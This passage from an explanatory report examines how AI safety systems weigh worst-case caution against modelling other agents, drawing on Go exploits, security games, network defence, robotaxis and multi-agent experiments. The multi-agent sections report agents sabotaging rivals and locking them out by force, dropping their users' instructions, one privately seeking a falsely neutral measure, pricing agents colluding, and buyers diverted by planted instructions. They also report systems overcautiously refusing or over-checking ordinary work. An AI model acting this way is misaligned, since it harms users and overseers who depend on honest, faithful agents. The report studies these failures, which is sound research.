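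An evaluator can make tests harder to recognise, for example by building them from records of real work, and can compare the results with behaviour in real use. If the two differ, the safety system should not use the test results to predict what the agent will do. A match is reassuring only for situations like those compared, because an agent could still behave differently when it saw an unusually valuable opportunity, which ordinary records rarely contain.

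### Weak players that beat strong programs

The deceivers in the examples so far were at least as sophisticated as their victims, but a less sophisticated one can also succeed, as happened in the board game Go. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by having it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. Their program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, yet human amateurs could easily beat their program.

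The adversarial program won by leading KataGo into mistakes that a person would not make. In the best-known version of the attack, it let KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the group. The researchers also showed that a human expert could learn the method and beat top programs without a computer's help.

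By 2024, several of the same researchers had tested three defences against the weakness, including repeated training against new attackers and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same trap. These results concern the Go programs of that period, so they do not show that any particular system in use today has a similar flaw.

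KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, which made it very strong against opponents that played well in familiar ways. But a player that beats almost everyone can still be highly exploitable, meaning that a specific counterstrategy beats it badly. Go is too large for anyone to calculate exploitability exactly, so such a weakness may remain hidden until someone searches for it.

A safety system that ranked other agents by general skill would have put the program that beat KataGo near the bottom. A level or λ fitted to that program's games against people would also have been low, and a defence based on that estimate would have been too weak. Preparing for the strongest known player would not have solved the problem either, because the strongest players did not use this attack.

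An operator therefore needs to know how well other agents can do against its own system. It can find out by training or instructing attackers against that system, as MaMa does with groups of agents. How often outsiders can practise against the system also matters, since the program that beat KataGo depended on playing a fixed copy of it many times. An operator can make this kind of attack harder, even without finding the weakness, by limiting such practice or changing the system before an attacker has finished learning.

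## What planning for the worst case costs

If a safety system plays a maximin strategy and does not model its counterpart, the counterpart has no model to manipulate. But this protection makes the system overcautious. It may assign guards to prevent attacks that hardly anyone attempts, leave useful work undone, or do damage through its own defenses, for instance by shutting down a healthy server. Researchers have measured these effects in security games with human attackers, in simulated computer networks, and in robots and cars that move among people.

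### People attacking a maximin defence

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play a game as attackers. Each player chose one of eight gates to attack, with three guards protecting them. Players saw how likely each gate was to have a guard and the payoffs for success and failure there, with each point worth one cent. The researchers tested ten defences on each of seven versions of the game, which had different payoffs, and reported at least 80 players for each combination. All the attackers were human, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI agents.

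The defences built on quantal response, the model in which costly errors are rarer than cheap ones, did significantly better than maximin in all seven versions. The published choices imply that the one with λ = 0.76 gained between 0.7 and 1.5 points more per attack than maximin, in games where the defender's payoffs ran from −11 to 10. These are the results for the first version:

| Defence | Defender's average result | Result at its weakest gate |
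|---|---|---|
| Maximin | −0.55 | −0.64 |
| Best response to quantal response (λ = 0.76) | 0.21 | −2.48 |
| Best response to a perfectly rational attacker | −1.59 | −4.02 |

Maximin lost points here by guarding gates that few people attacked. It gave gate 1 a 74% chance of protection and gate 4 only 6%, because the defender would lose 8 points if an attack on gate 1 succeeded but only 1 point at gate 4. But only 6% of the players attacked gate 1, while 50% attacked gate 4. The quantal-response defence protected gate 1 less and gates 4, 6 and 7 more, and those three gates received 72% of the attacks against it.

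The defence that assumed a perfectly rational attacker did worst of the three. It made all eight gates almost equally attractive to the attacker and relied on the attacker to break ties in the defender's favour. But 23% of the players picked the gate that suited the defender best, while 36% chose gate 8, which had a guard 7% of the time. The defender lost about 4 points on average from each attack on gate 8. Assuming a perfectly rational attacker can therefore be risky, because the defence may depend on the attacker making no mistakes.

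The value of maximin's guarantee depends on how often an attacker finds the weakest gate. Suppose the attacker targets the gate where the defence does worst with probability q, and otherwise behaves like these players. In the first version, the quantal-response defence does better than maximin until q reaches about 29%. Across the seven versions, the break-even point ranges from about 18% to 51%. An operator who thought an AI agent had a 50% chance of finding the weakest gate would expect to do better with maximin in six of the seven.

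The quantal-response model also didn't account for some players' attraction to whichever gate had the least protection, even when it offered a poor expected payoff. In two further games, the standard quantal-response defences left a gate almost unguarded, although the defender would lose 6 points or more from an attack there. Over 10% of the players attacked it. When Yang and colleagues added this attraction to the model, the new defence gave that gate more protection and did significantly better in both games.

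A defence that assumes attackers are poorly informed can become a liability as they learn. Pita (2010) reports an earlier experiment with 178 engineering students, which included a zero-sum game. One alternative defence assumed that attackers have an anchoring bias and see the guards as more evenly spread than they are. It significantly outperformed maximin against students who had watched the guards for five rounds, but did worse against those who had watched for 20 or who knew the exact probabilities.

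### Limiting the harm from an attacker's mistakes

A defence can also guard against mistakes without predicting them. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH, which ties the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to what the mistake costs the attacker. Let A and D be the attacker's and defender's expected payoffs at the target that is best for the attacker. For every other target t that is not fully guarded, MATCH requires

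D − (defender's payoff at t) ≤ β × (A − attacker's payoff at t).

With β = 1, an attacker's mistake lowers the defender's payoff by no more than it lowers the attacker's own. If a mistake doesn't lower the attacker's payoff, it can't lower the defender's either, which removes the weakness that the players found at gate 8. Setting β to 0 gives the same guaranteed result as maximin, while a very large β brings back the perfect-rationality defence. MATCH still requires the attacker's payoffs, but not a record of past attacks.

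Pita and colleagues tested MATCH with β = 1 against the quantal-response defence in 104 games, which 363 people played 8,823 times. In the 100 new games, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in 6. A statistical test rejected the quantal-response model's predictions in 83 of those games. The researchers then fitted λ separately for 15 of the games that MATCH had won and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. In a rematch with these values, MATCH won eight games and the other seven had no clear winner. The rematch favoured MATCH because it used only games MATCH had already won, but the spread in λ is further evidence that a value fitted in one game may not suit another.

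A better model reversed the result. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the quantal-response formula but replaced the attacker's expected payoff with a weighted sum:

−9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty).

The researchers learned the new model's weights from 33 people playing ten games. Under these weights, a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of meeting a guard deters an attacker as much as a cut of about 2.7 points in the reward. The model's predictions fitted the choices in 51 of 100 test games, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response.

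They then compared a defence based on this model with MATCH in 22 sets of payoffs. Across these and their other tests, 547 people played 11,102 games. The table counts only statistically significant differences as wins.

| Attackers and game | Fitted model won | No clear difference | MATCH won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 gates, MATCH improved with the same model | 5 | 14 | 3 |
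| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Much of the fitted model's advantage disappeared when MATCH used the same weighted sum and a β tuned with it. The gain came largely from better knowledge of the attackers, most of which a defence that limits its losses could also use.

The experts were 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. Fitting ordinary quantal response to their choices gave λ = 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers. The model won less often against them, perhaps because they made fewer mistakes or because its weights were fitted to other people's choices. The smaller sample also made significant differences harder to find. Even the experts were far from perfectly rational, and the fitted model beat the defence that assumed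 perfect rationality in all 22 sets of payoffs, significantly in 19.

Neither of these trials included maximin, so they compare two ways of relaxing caution and do not measure the cost of full caution.

Security agencies have since used models of this kind in the field. Żychowski and Mańdziuk list several systems developed from security games, including PROTECT, which randomises US Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour, and PAWS, which plans patrols against poachers in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Rangers tested PAWS there in 2014 with a model in which poachers choose imperfectly. This use shows that the models are practical, but we cannot tell from patrol records what the poachers would have done if the rangers had followed a maximin plan.

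### A pessimistic network defender

In the gate games, a misplaced guard wasted protection but did no harm. The strongest actions for defending a computer network, however, interrupt its users. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) set out to measure what a defender loses by overestimating an attacker's knowledge.

The simulation uses a network of 50 computers with random connections. The attacker starts on one computer, spreads ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) and wins by controlling more than 80% of the network. On each turn the defender can do nothing, scan for intruders, make a computer slightly or much harder to attack, or restore it to its original state. The defender wins by removing the attacker or by holding out until the time limit. Alerts are unreliable because harmless activity triggers some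 of them.

Both sides learned by trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning). An "optimistic" defender trained against an attacker that could see only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, while a "pessimistic" defender trained against one that could see everything the defender saw. After 3,000 training games, the researchers evaluated the defenders in 500 games against both kinds of attacker and a scripted attacker that neither had faced in training.

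The optimistic defender did significantly better on average across the settings, although both did well against the scripted attacker. The two chose different actions:

| Action | Pessimistic defender | Optimistic defender |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 1.4% |
| Scan | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Make a computer slightly harder to attack | 16.1% | 20.7% |
| Make a computer much harder to attack | 38.8% | 41.3% |
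| Restore a computer | 41.9% | 33.4% |

Restoring a computer carried the largest penalty of any action, 6 points, because it takes the computer away from its users. But action penalties explain little of the difference in reward between the defenders. Under the experiment's penalties, the pessimistic defender lost about 4.3 points per turn and the optimistic one about 4.0. Over 500 turns, that gap comes to roughly 170 points, while a win was worth 5,000, so a large difference in average reward would have to come mainly from winning less often.

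Either caution or poor training could have caused these losses. A defender that had found its best strategy against the fully informed attacker would do at least as well against that attacker as a defender trained for something else. But Galinkin and colleagues report that the pessimistic defender settled into a local optimum, a strategy that small changes do not improve although much better ones exist. It learned to lose by less rather than to win. Its results became even worse when they extended training to as many as 10,000 games, although more training should not make a true maximin strategy worse.

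The learning method probably contributed to the poor result. It works best when the learner can see the whole situation and the opponent's behaviour stays the same, and neither was true here. The 500 evaluation games also reused the same trained defenders, so they do not measure how much the outcome would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training against an overwhelming opponent can produce a bad defender, which matters to operators who have no other practical option, but it is weak evidence about how much performance a correctly calculated maximin strategy would sacrifice.

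Galinkin and colleagues also varied the penalties for all actions together, and the pessimistic defender's behaviour barely changed. They did not report raising the penalty for restoration relative to the other actions, which would have been a better test of whether the defender would give up its most heavily penalised habit.

In one respect the experiment may understate the cost of pessimism, because every game contained an attacker. Real networks are free of attackers much of the time, and restoring a computer then achieves nothing. The paper gives a formula for how often alerts occur. If m is the probability that an attacker is present, p the chance of detecting it on a given turn and f the chance of a false alert, then

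probability of an alert = (1 − m)f + m(p + f − pf).

Suppose m = 5%, p = 50% and f = 10%. An alert then occurs on about 12% of turns, and an attacker is present for only 22% of alerts. If restoring the computer always removed the attacker, doing so after every alert would be worthwhile only if an attack did at least 4.5 times as much damage as a needless restoration. A defender that assumes an attacker is always present does not weigh the damage from an attack against the damage from needless restorations.

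An earlier paper, *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (2022), reports a similar result with a simpler model. The best defence against an all-knowing attacker is very aggressive, and a more accurate assumption about the attacker may leave users with more working time.

More recent work suggests that training a defender against stronger attackers need not make it much worse against weaker ones. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) started with defenders that could handle two scripted attackers in a simulated company network. They then trained new attackers with extra abilities, such as flooding a server with traffic and breaking in using a method that the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. After further training against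 these new attackers, the defenders did much better against them and remained robust against the original two.

The two results do not contradict each other, because Potteiger and colleagues gave their attackers new actions, whereas Galinkin and colleagues gave theirs more information. The order of training may also matter. A defender that first learns to beat ordinary attackers can build on what it learned when it faces stronger ones, while the pessimistic defender faced a fully informed attacker from the start.

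### Robots that freeze

In some settings, a cautious system can do nothing useful. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this in 2010 as the freezing robot problem. A robot crossing a crowd predicts where each person might go and looks for a path that avoids all of those places. Once the crowd is dense enough, every path forward looks unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours, even though a person could walk through.

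Uncertainty about where one pedestrian will go can block a robot's path. Suppose a robot is in a corridor 4 metres wide, and someone is walking towards it down the middle at 1.3 metres per second. That person could turn and reach either wall in about a second and a half. If the robot must avoid every place the person could be, any safe way past can take no longer than that.

Trautman and Krause argued that predicting each person's path more precisely would not keep the robot from freezing. In a dense crowd, there may be no gap wide enough for the robot even if it knows everyone's intended path exactly. People get through because they make room for one another, and a planner that treats them as moving obstacles leaves out this cooperation.

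Trautman, Krause and two colleagues later tested this in 488 robot runs in a busy university cafeteria. At densities near one person per square metre, a planner that expected people to cooperate performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. The result shows that ignoring how others will respond can reduce safety as well as speed, although the planner that predicted people separately was not a maximin planner.

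The gatekeeper can freeze in a similar way. Suppose it can shut down both servers for an hour, which stops every attack but loses 2 in missed business. Its maximin strategy is then to keep them shut permanently, because a certain loss of 2 is better than the 2.86 it could lose by inspecting traffic. This strategy does not depend on how rare attacks are. If an attack comes only once in 100 hours, inspecting would lose about 0.03 an hour on average, roughly a seventieth of the loss from staying shut.

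### When the precaution does the damage

Self-driving cars face the same problem on public roads, so Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assumes that other drivers stay within reasonable limits. A car that stops to protect its passengers is also an obstacle that can cause problems for everyone else.

A safety check that delays one car by a few seconds can add to congestion when many cars need it at once. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut left many traffic lights dark. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat dark junctions as four-way stops, but the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that so many requests arrived at once that some cars had to wait and added to the congestion.

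Braking can also be harmful if it surprises the driver behind. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator began investigating Cruise, another robotaxi company, after reports that its cars braked too hard or stopped in traffic. Cruise recalled almost 1,200 vehicles in 2024 to correct unexpected braking that increased the risk of being hit from behind.

An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 was much more serious. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and then stopped. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car took its usual precaution of pulling over and dragged her about 6 metres. The cause was a perception error, not overestimating the danger from another driver, but a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer was worse than staying still.

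Despite these incidents, taking more risks might not make self-driving cars safer. In a 2025 study by Waymo researchers covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the company's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. Careful driving may account for part of this, along with better sensors and constant attention. The study cannot separate these causes, so it does not show how much caution is best.

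An attacker can also exploit a system's precautions. In Potteiger and colleagues' simulation, the defender loses points whenever it restores a computer, because this interrupts ordinary users, but the attacker gains nothing from the interruption. A real attacker might want to interrupt users, and could do so by triggering alerts on healthy computers so that the defender takes them offline one after another, without breaking into any of them.

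A maximin strategy accounts for such harm only if the operator includes it in the payoffs. If shutting down the two servers also delayed urgent payments and raised the hourly loss from 2 to 5, the maximin gatekeeper would go back to inspecting traffic. If the operator left out that harm, permanent shutdown would still be the maximin choice.

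## Trust and suspicion in groups of AI agents

The maximin gatekeeper faces a single attacker and never has to believe anything the attacker says. In a group, a safety system often depends on what other agents report, so it can err by believing false reports or by rejecting true ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) measures both errors in Claude models, and so tests whether an operator can apply one level of caution to every agent.

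### Believing a liar

In one experiment, a listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it cannot see. Four scripted scouts send it reports, such as how fast a route is. Each scout knows only part of the world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Because the scouts' knowledge overlaps, a lie will eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody warns the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

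Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple rules. One rule averages all the reports, and the other drops a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5, the best model in the test, kept its routing accuracy near 0.85, while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Newer models generally did better, and the ranking was the same in every scenario.

The second rule counts contradictions between reports, so it doesn't require a theory of why a scout lies. But it works only where reports overlap, and a scout that lied only about things nobody else could see would never trigger it.

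### Ignoring the one agent that knows

The opposite error appears in what psychologists call a hidden-profile task. In this task, the facts everyone in a group shares point to the wrong choice, and each member also holds a fact nobody else has. The group can find the right choice only by combining these private facts.

Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Across 400 runs per model, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of runs for Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. If four agents voted at random, at least three would choose correctly 31% of the time, so even after discussion, most of the other models' groups did little better than guessing, or worse.

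People have the same difficulty. A meta-analysis of experiments with human groups, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that the groups talked much more about shared facts than about private ones and were less likely to reach the right answer when the facts were scattered among members. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) compared people with LLMs on three tasks. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when the model had all the facts from the start.

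On a larger set of 65 tasks, groups built from 15 models averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Larger groups did worse. Li and colleagues found that distrust was not the main reason the groups failed. Agents made good use of a private fact once another agent stated it, but they seldom considered what the others might know and had not said. Exchanging information in a more structured way improved the results substantially. If the problem is that agents don't share what they know, making them more trusting will not solve it, because they can't use facts that nobody has stated.

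### Mistaking a rival for a saboteur

Anthropic also put three copies of a model on a shared project and gave them four hours to translate a program into another programming language. Each copy had instructions to use a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed.

Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, when the obstruction actually came from conflicting orders. Each model then began to interfere with the others' work while defending its own, which helped to create the hostile rivals it had planned for.

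Anthropic ran this 120 times per model and classified each run by how it ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed to a settlement. Of the Mythos 5 runs, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Anthropic attributes their escalation to repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Success often depended on agents explaining their orders to one another, and in many successful runs the agents also cleaned up the damage and asked a person to step in.

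The 98% figure reflects only how runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. That sequence is acceptable only if the damage can be undone. The operators may also not have wanted a truce. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their own users' instructions. One agent wrote in its reasoning about finding a measure that looked neutral but would favour its own language.

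Agents can avoid such fights by working separately, but this limits collaboration. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together for 12 hours, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but rarely managed to merge their changes. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work, though every group's game was poor.

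Agents lose less by working separately when they do not need one another's results. In a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the forum group used about four times as much computation, and roughly half of the flaws it found were in code the separate agents had not been told to search. Within the same code, the two methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw. The groups found only 12 flaws in common, so an operator could benefit from running both.

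### Harm without hostility

A safety system that watches for hostile agents can miss harm from agents that cooperate with each other. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price for their goods and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version, sellers undercut one another until the price falls to the wholesale level. When the agents had a private channel, they instead began to coordinate almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

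Even with every direct channel removed, the agents read one another's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it does not report how far above wholesale the matched prices were. Fully competitive sellers with equal costs would also charge equal prices, so the private channel provides stronger evidence of collusion.

Neither of the earlier kinds of forecast would help much here. A worst-case model of an attacker is meant to find agents trying to cause damage, and these agents were only trying to make money. A model of shallow reasoners would predict that the sellers undercut each other instead of matching prices. If the silent price matching was collusion, cutting off the private channel is not enough. A regulator or marketplace would have to compare prices with costs, which it can do without judging whether the sellers are friendly.

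### Whether one dial controls both errors

Anthropic concludes that trust cannot be just a matter of being more or less suspicious overall. More suspicion protects a listener from a lying scout, but it also makes a group more likely to dismiss the one member who has the decisive fact. Reducing suspicion to avoid that mistake leaves the listener exposed to the scout's lies again.

A small calculation supports the argument. Suppose that in 100 cases one agent disagrees with all the others. In 50 of them it is lying, and in the other 50 it alone knows the truth. A listener that believes dissenters with probability b will on average make

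50b + 50(1 − b) = 50 errors,

whatever the value of b. The listener can do better only by telling the cases apart. In the scout test, the liar contradicts others who saw the same thing. In a hidden-profile task, nobody else has seen the dissenter's fact, so nobody can contradict it. A listener that rejected dissenters only when other witnesses contradicted them would make no errors, provided that every liar spoke about something others had seen. If 10 of the 50 liars chose subjects that nobody could check, it would make 10 errors, still far fewer than 50.

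The experiments support the conclusion less directly, because Anthropic compared different models rather than making one model more suspicious and measuring whether its hidden-profile score fell. Models that were better at resisting the liar also tended to be better at hidden profiles. Mythos 5 was the best at resisting the liar and by far the best at hidden profiles, and it almost always ended conflicts in a truce. An operator who can choose a better model may therefore reduce both errors at once, even if adjusting a weaker model's level of suspicion would not.

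Results from one model are weak evidence of a trend, and the older results show no clear pattern. Anthropic notes that more capable models are not always better at settling conflicts and can be quicker to use force. Too much trust and too much suspicion can also occur together. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a live platform with more than 100 agents, where a planted accusation drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Many of these agents believed the accuser too easily and so distrusted an innocent agent.

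### When a partner is worth checking

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) is the best independent test of the dial. Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners and decides three times whether to rely on them, check them, help them or do the work itself. The prompt states all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

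Checking is worthwhile only if the information it reveals is expected to save more than the check costs. In one scenario, a trial of a junior colleague cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models still bought it. The exception, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at all three steps in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

In one group of 74 scenarios, an initial check was worth its price in 42 and not in the other 32. Claude Sonnet 5 bought an unnecessary check in 29 of the 32, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Over half of all the unnecessary checks would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. If unnecessary checking were every model's only fault, making the models more trusting would help. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.8 27B also skipped worthwhile checks, in 8 and 5 of the 42 scenarios respectively. Making these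 two models more trusting would reduce their unnecessary checks but lead them to skip more worthwhile ones.

Some mistakes did seem to come from a wrongly set level of caution. In a scenario about contracts, the best response was to keep the ordinary contract after a partner's success and switch to one that paid for performance after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. They adjusted in the right direction but were one step too cautious both times.

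Caution can also prevent a system from learning whom to trust. In another scenario, a planner could follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both had a slightly lower expected cost at first, 1.837 compared with 1.860. But the planner then learned only whether at least one route had worked, whereas by relying on one adviser it learned whether that adviser was good. Over three rounds, the expected cost was 9.282 for reserving both routes and 8.681 for relying on one adviser. Chu and Huang found 15 scenarios with this structure. Sol chose to learn in all 15, Sonnet in one and Haiku in none. Yet when the same kind of information was for sale as a separate audit, Sonnet bought it in all seven scenarios that allowed a comparison.

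More accurate forecasts did not reliably fix these errors. In 24 scenarios, the models received the exact probabilities of each partner's condition, calculated from the evidence so far. Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. A safety system can therefore choose badly even when it has accurate probabilities for its counterpart's condition.

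All of these partners followed stated rules and none tried to deceive, so GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score is weak evidence of how it would treat a clever liar. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) studied agents that have to judge their partners from experience. Four agents each know one part of a password, and the team escapes if one of them submits the whole password correctly. An agent can pay one coin to check a part it does not know. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if no agent submits a password, the game kills one at random. Three of the agents run the model being tested, and the fourth follows a script that controls how reliable it is.

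Models differ in how much they check strangers, so Chen compared each with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Partner always reliable | Partner failed once, in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
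| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Four of the models learned to check a reliable team far less, but Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. It did worst in every scenario where the partner sometimes failed, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision rather than from trusting a wrong answer. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. The size of the effect depends on the game's rules, since killing agents for waiting makes caution look bad. Gemini 2.5 Flash might have done well if waiting had carried no penalty.

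After a failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed many more of their checks at the agent that had failed, while Opus and Sonnet spread theirs over the whole team, including agents that had never made a mistake. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at a partner that had failed in two games in a row, but only 24% when the same two failures came far apart, about the same as after a single failure. A deceptive agent could take advantage of this by spacing out the harm it does.

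Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 learned to trust a reliable team in Chen's game, but they failed more often than the other models to reach a truce over the shared project. A model's willingness to trust in one setting is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a rival in another.

### Manipulation between trading agents

Researchers can use markets to test trust when the other side has a reason to mislead. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), buying agents look for a restaurant or contractor that meets a customer's needs at the lowest price, and selling agents answer questions and make offers. To test whether buying agents could be manipulated, the researchers gave some businesses descriptions with false awards, invented reviews, frightening claims about competitors, or instructions aimed at the buying agent.

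Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically unaffected by any of these. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool, and the planted instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. Taken alone, these results suggest that better models are better at distrust.

The same buyers all strongly preferred the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, which gave the fastest seller an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones. Although Sonnet 4.5 resisted false claims, it was among the most extreme, and in some conditions it took the first offer every time rather than comparing offers. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the value that customers got from the market fell by 65% with the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4% with GPT-4o.

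Later work by some of the same researchers also limits what can be concluded from the manipulation result. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 strange bargaining tactics, then tested them in a small market where a seller valued each coffee bean at $4 and a buyer valued it at $8. When GPT-5.1 played both sides without these tactics, all 1,000 negotiations ended at a price that benefited both. When the buyer used the tactics, such as citing an imaginary treaty that capped the price at $2, the seller sometimes accepted less than $4.

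Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly covers tricks that work on people, so a pretext too silly to fool a person may still work on a model. Their result shows that resistance to familiar tricks may not extend to unfamiliar ones, but it does not overturn the earlier finding about Sonnet 4.5, because they tested a different model. A fixed rule against selling below $4 would have prevented all the seller's losses, even if the seller had recognised none of the tricks.

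### Coordination when the stakes are high

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose well together in 1,535 short scenarios about matters such as weapons, elections and medicine. Each scenario is structured as a simple two-player game. The model advises each side separately, without knowing what it told the other. Across 15 models, mostly from 2025, the two pieces of advice led to the best total result in 61% of scenarios.

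The table gives that percentage for three of the games and six of the models. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the shared-network example. In Stag Hunt, both sides do best if they both take a risk, but a side that takes it alone does badly. Either side can instead choose a safe option with a modest payoff.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
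| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

Stag Hunt isolates overcaution, because the safe option is the maximin choice and a side's only reason to refuse the joint risk is doubt about the other. Both sides chose the safe option in about 19% of these scenarios on average, and in 42% for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash usually took the risk in Stag Hunt but seldom cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so a single measure of how trusting it is would misrepresent its behavior in one of the two games.

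Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its score. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, averaged 72%, while GPT-5.2 averaged 63%. Pairing different models lowered the score by a further 6 points on average. The most cooperative models accounted for most of that drop, because they trusted counterparts that did not trust them in return.

The researchers then tested six of the models in changed situations. In one version, each side heard that the other had promised to take the cooperative action. In Chicken, this raised crashes from 6% of scenarios to 26% when the promise was a message and to 38% when it was a binding contract. The best response to a driver who will swerve is to go straight, and both sides often did so, each expecting the other to swerve.

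A trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each side worked much better, raising the share of best results from 62% to about 93%. But the mediator always recommended the action that led to a good joint outcome, and the prompt described it as respected and independent. The result therefore measures how readily the models follow a trusted adviser. Cobben and colleagues did not test a dishonest mediator, whose advice the models might have followed just as readily.

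## How stakes, repetition and shared models change the answer

Chu and Huang gave their models every probability and cost. A safety system will rarely have that information about an unfamiliar agent, but it can still work out the probability of deception above which refusing to deal is the better choice.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that dealing with an honest counterpart gains g, dealing with a deceptive one loses L, and refusing leaves everything as it was. If the probability of deception is p, a deal has an expected value of

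(1 − p)g − pL = g − p(g + L),

which is positive only if

p < g / (g + L).

With g = 5 and L = 20, the system should deal only if p is below 5/25, or 20%. At p = 10%, a deal gains 2.5 on average, and at p = 30%, it loses 2.5.

The same rule explains why the gatekeeper changed its strategy at q = 3/7. Relying on the random-attacker model did about 0.86 better than maximin if the model was right and about 1.14 worse if it was wrong, and 0.86 / (0.86 + 1.14) is about 3/7.

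Refusing can itself bring a gain or a loss. If the safety system could do the work itself for a gain of 2, working with an honest counterpart would add only 3 and working with a deceptive one would leave it 22 worse off, so the threshold would fall to 12%. If refusing delayed an urgent repair, for a loss of 5, the threshold would rise to 40%.

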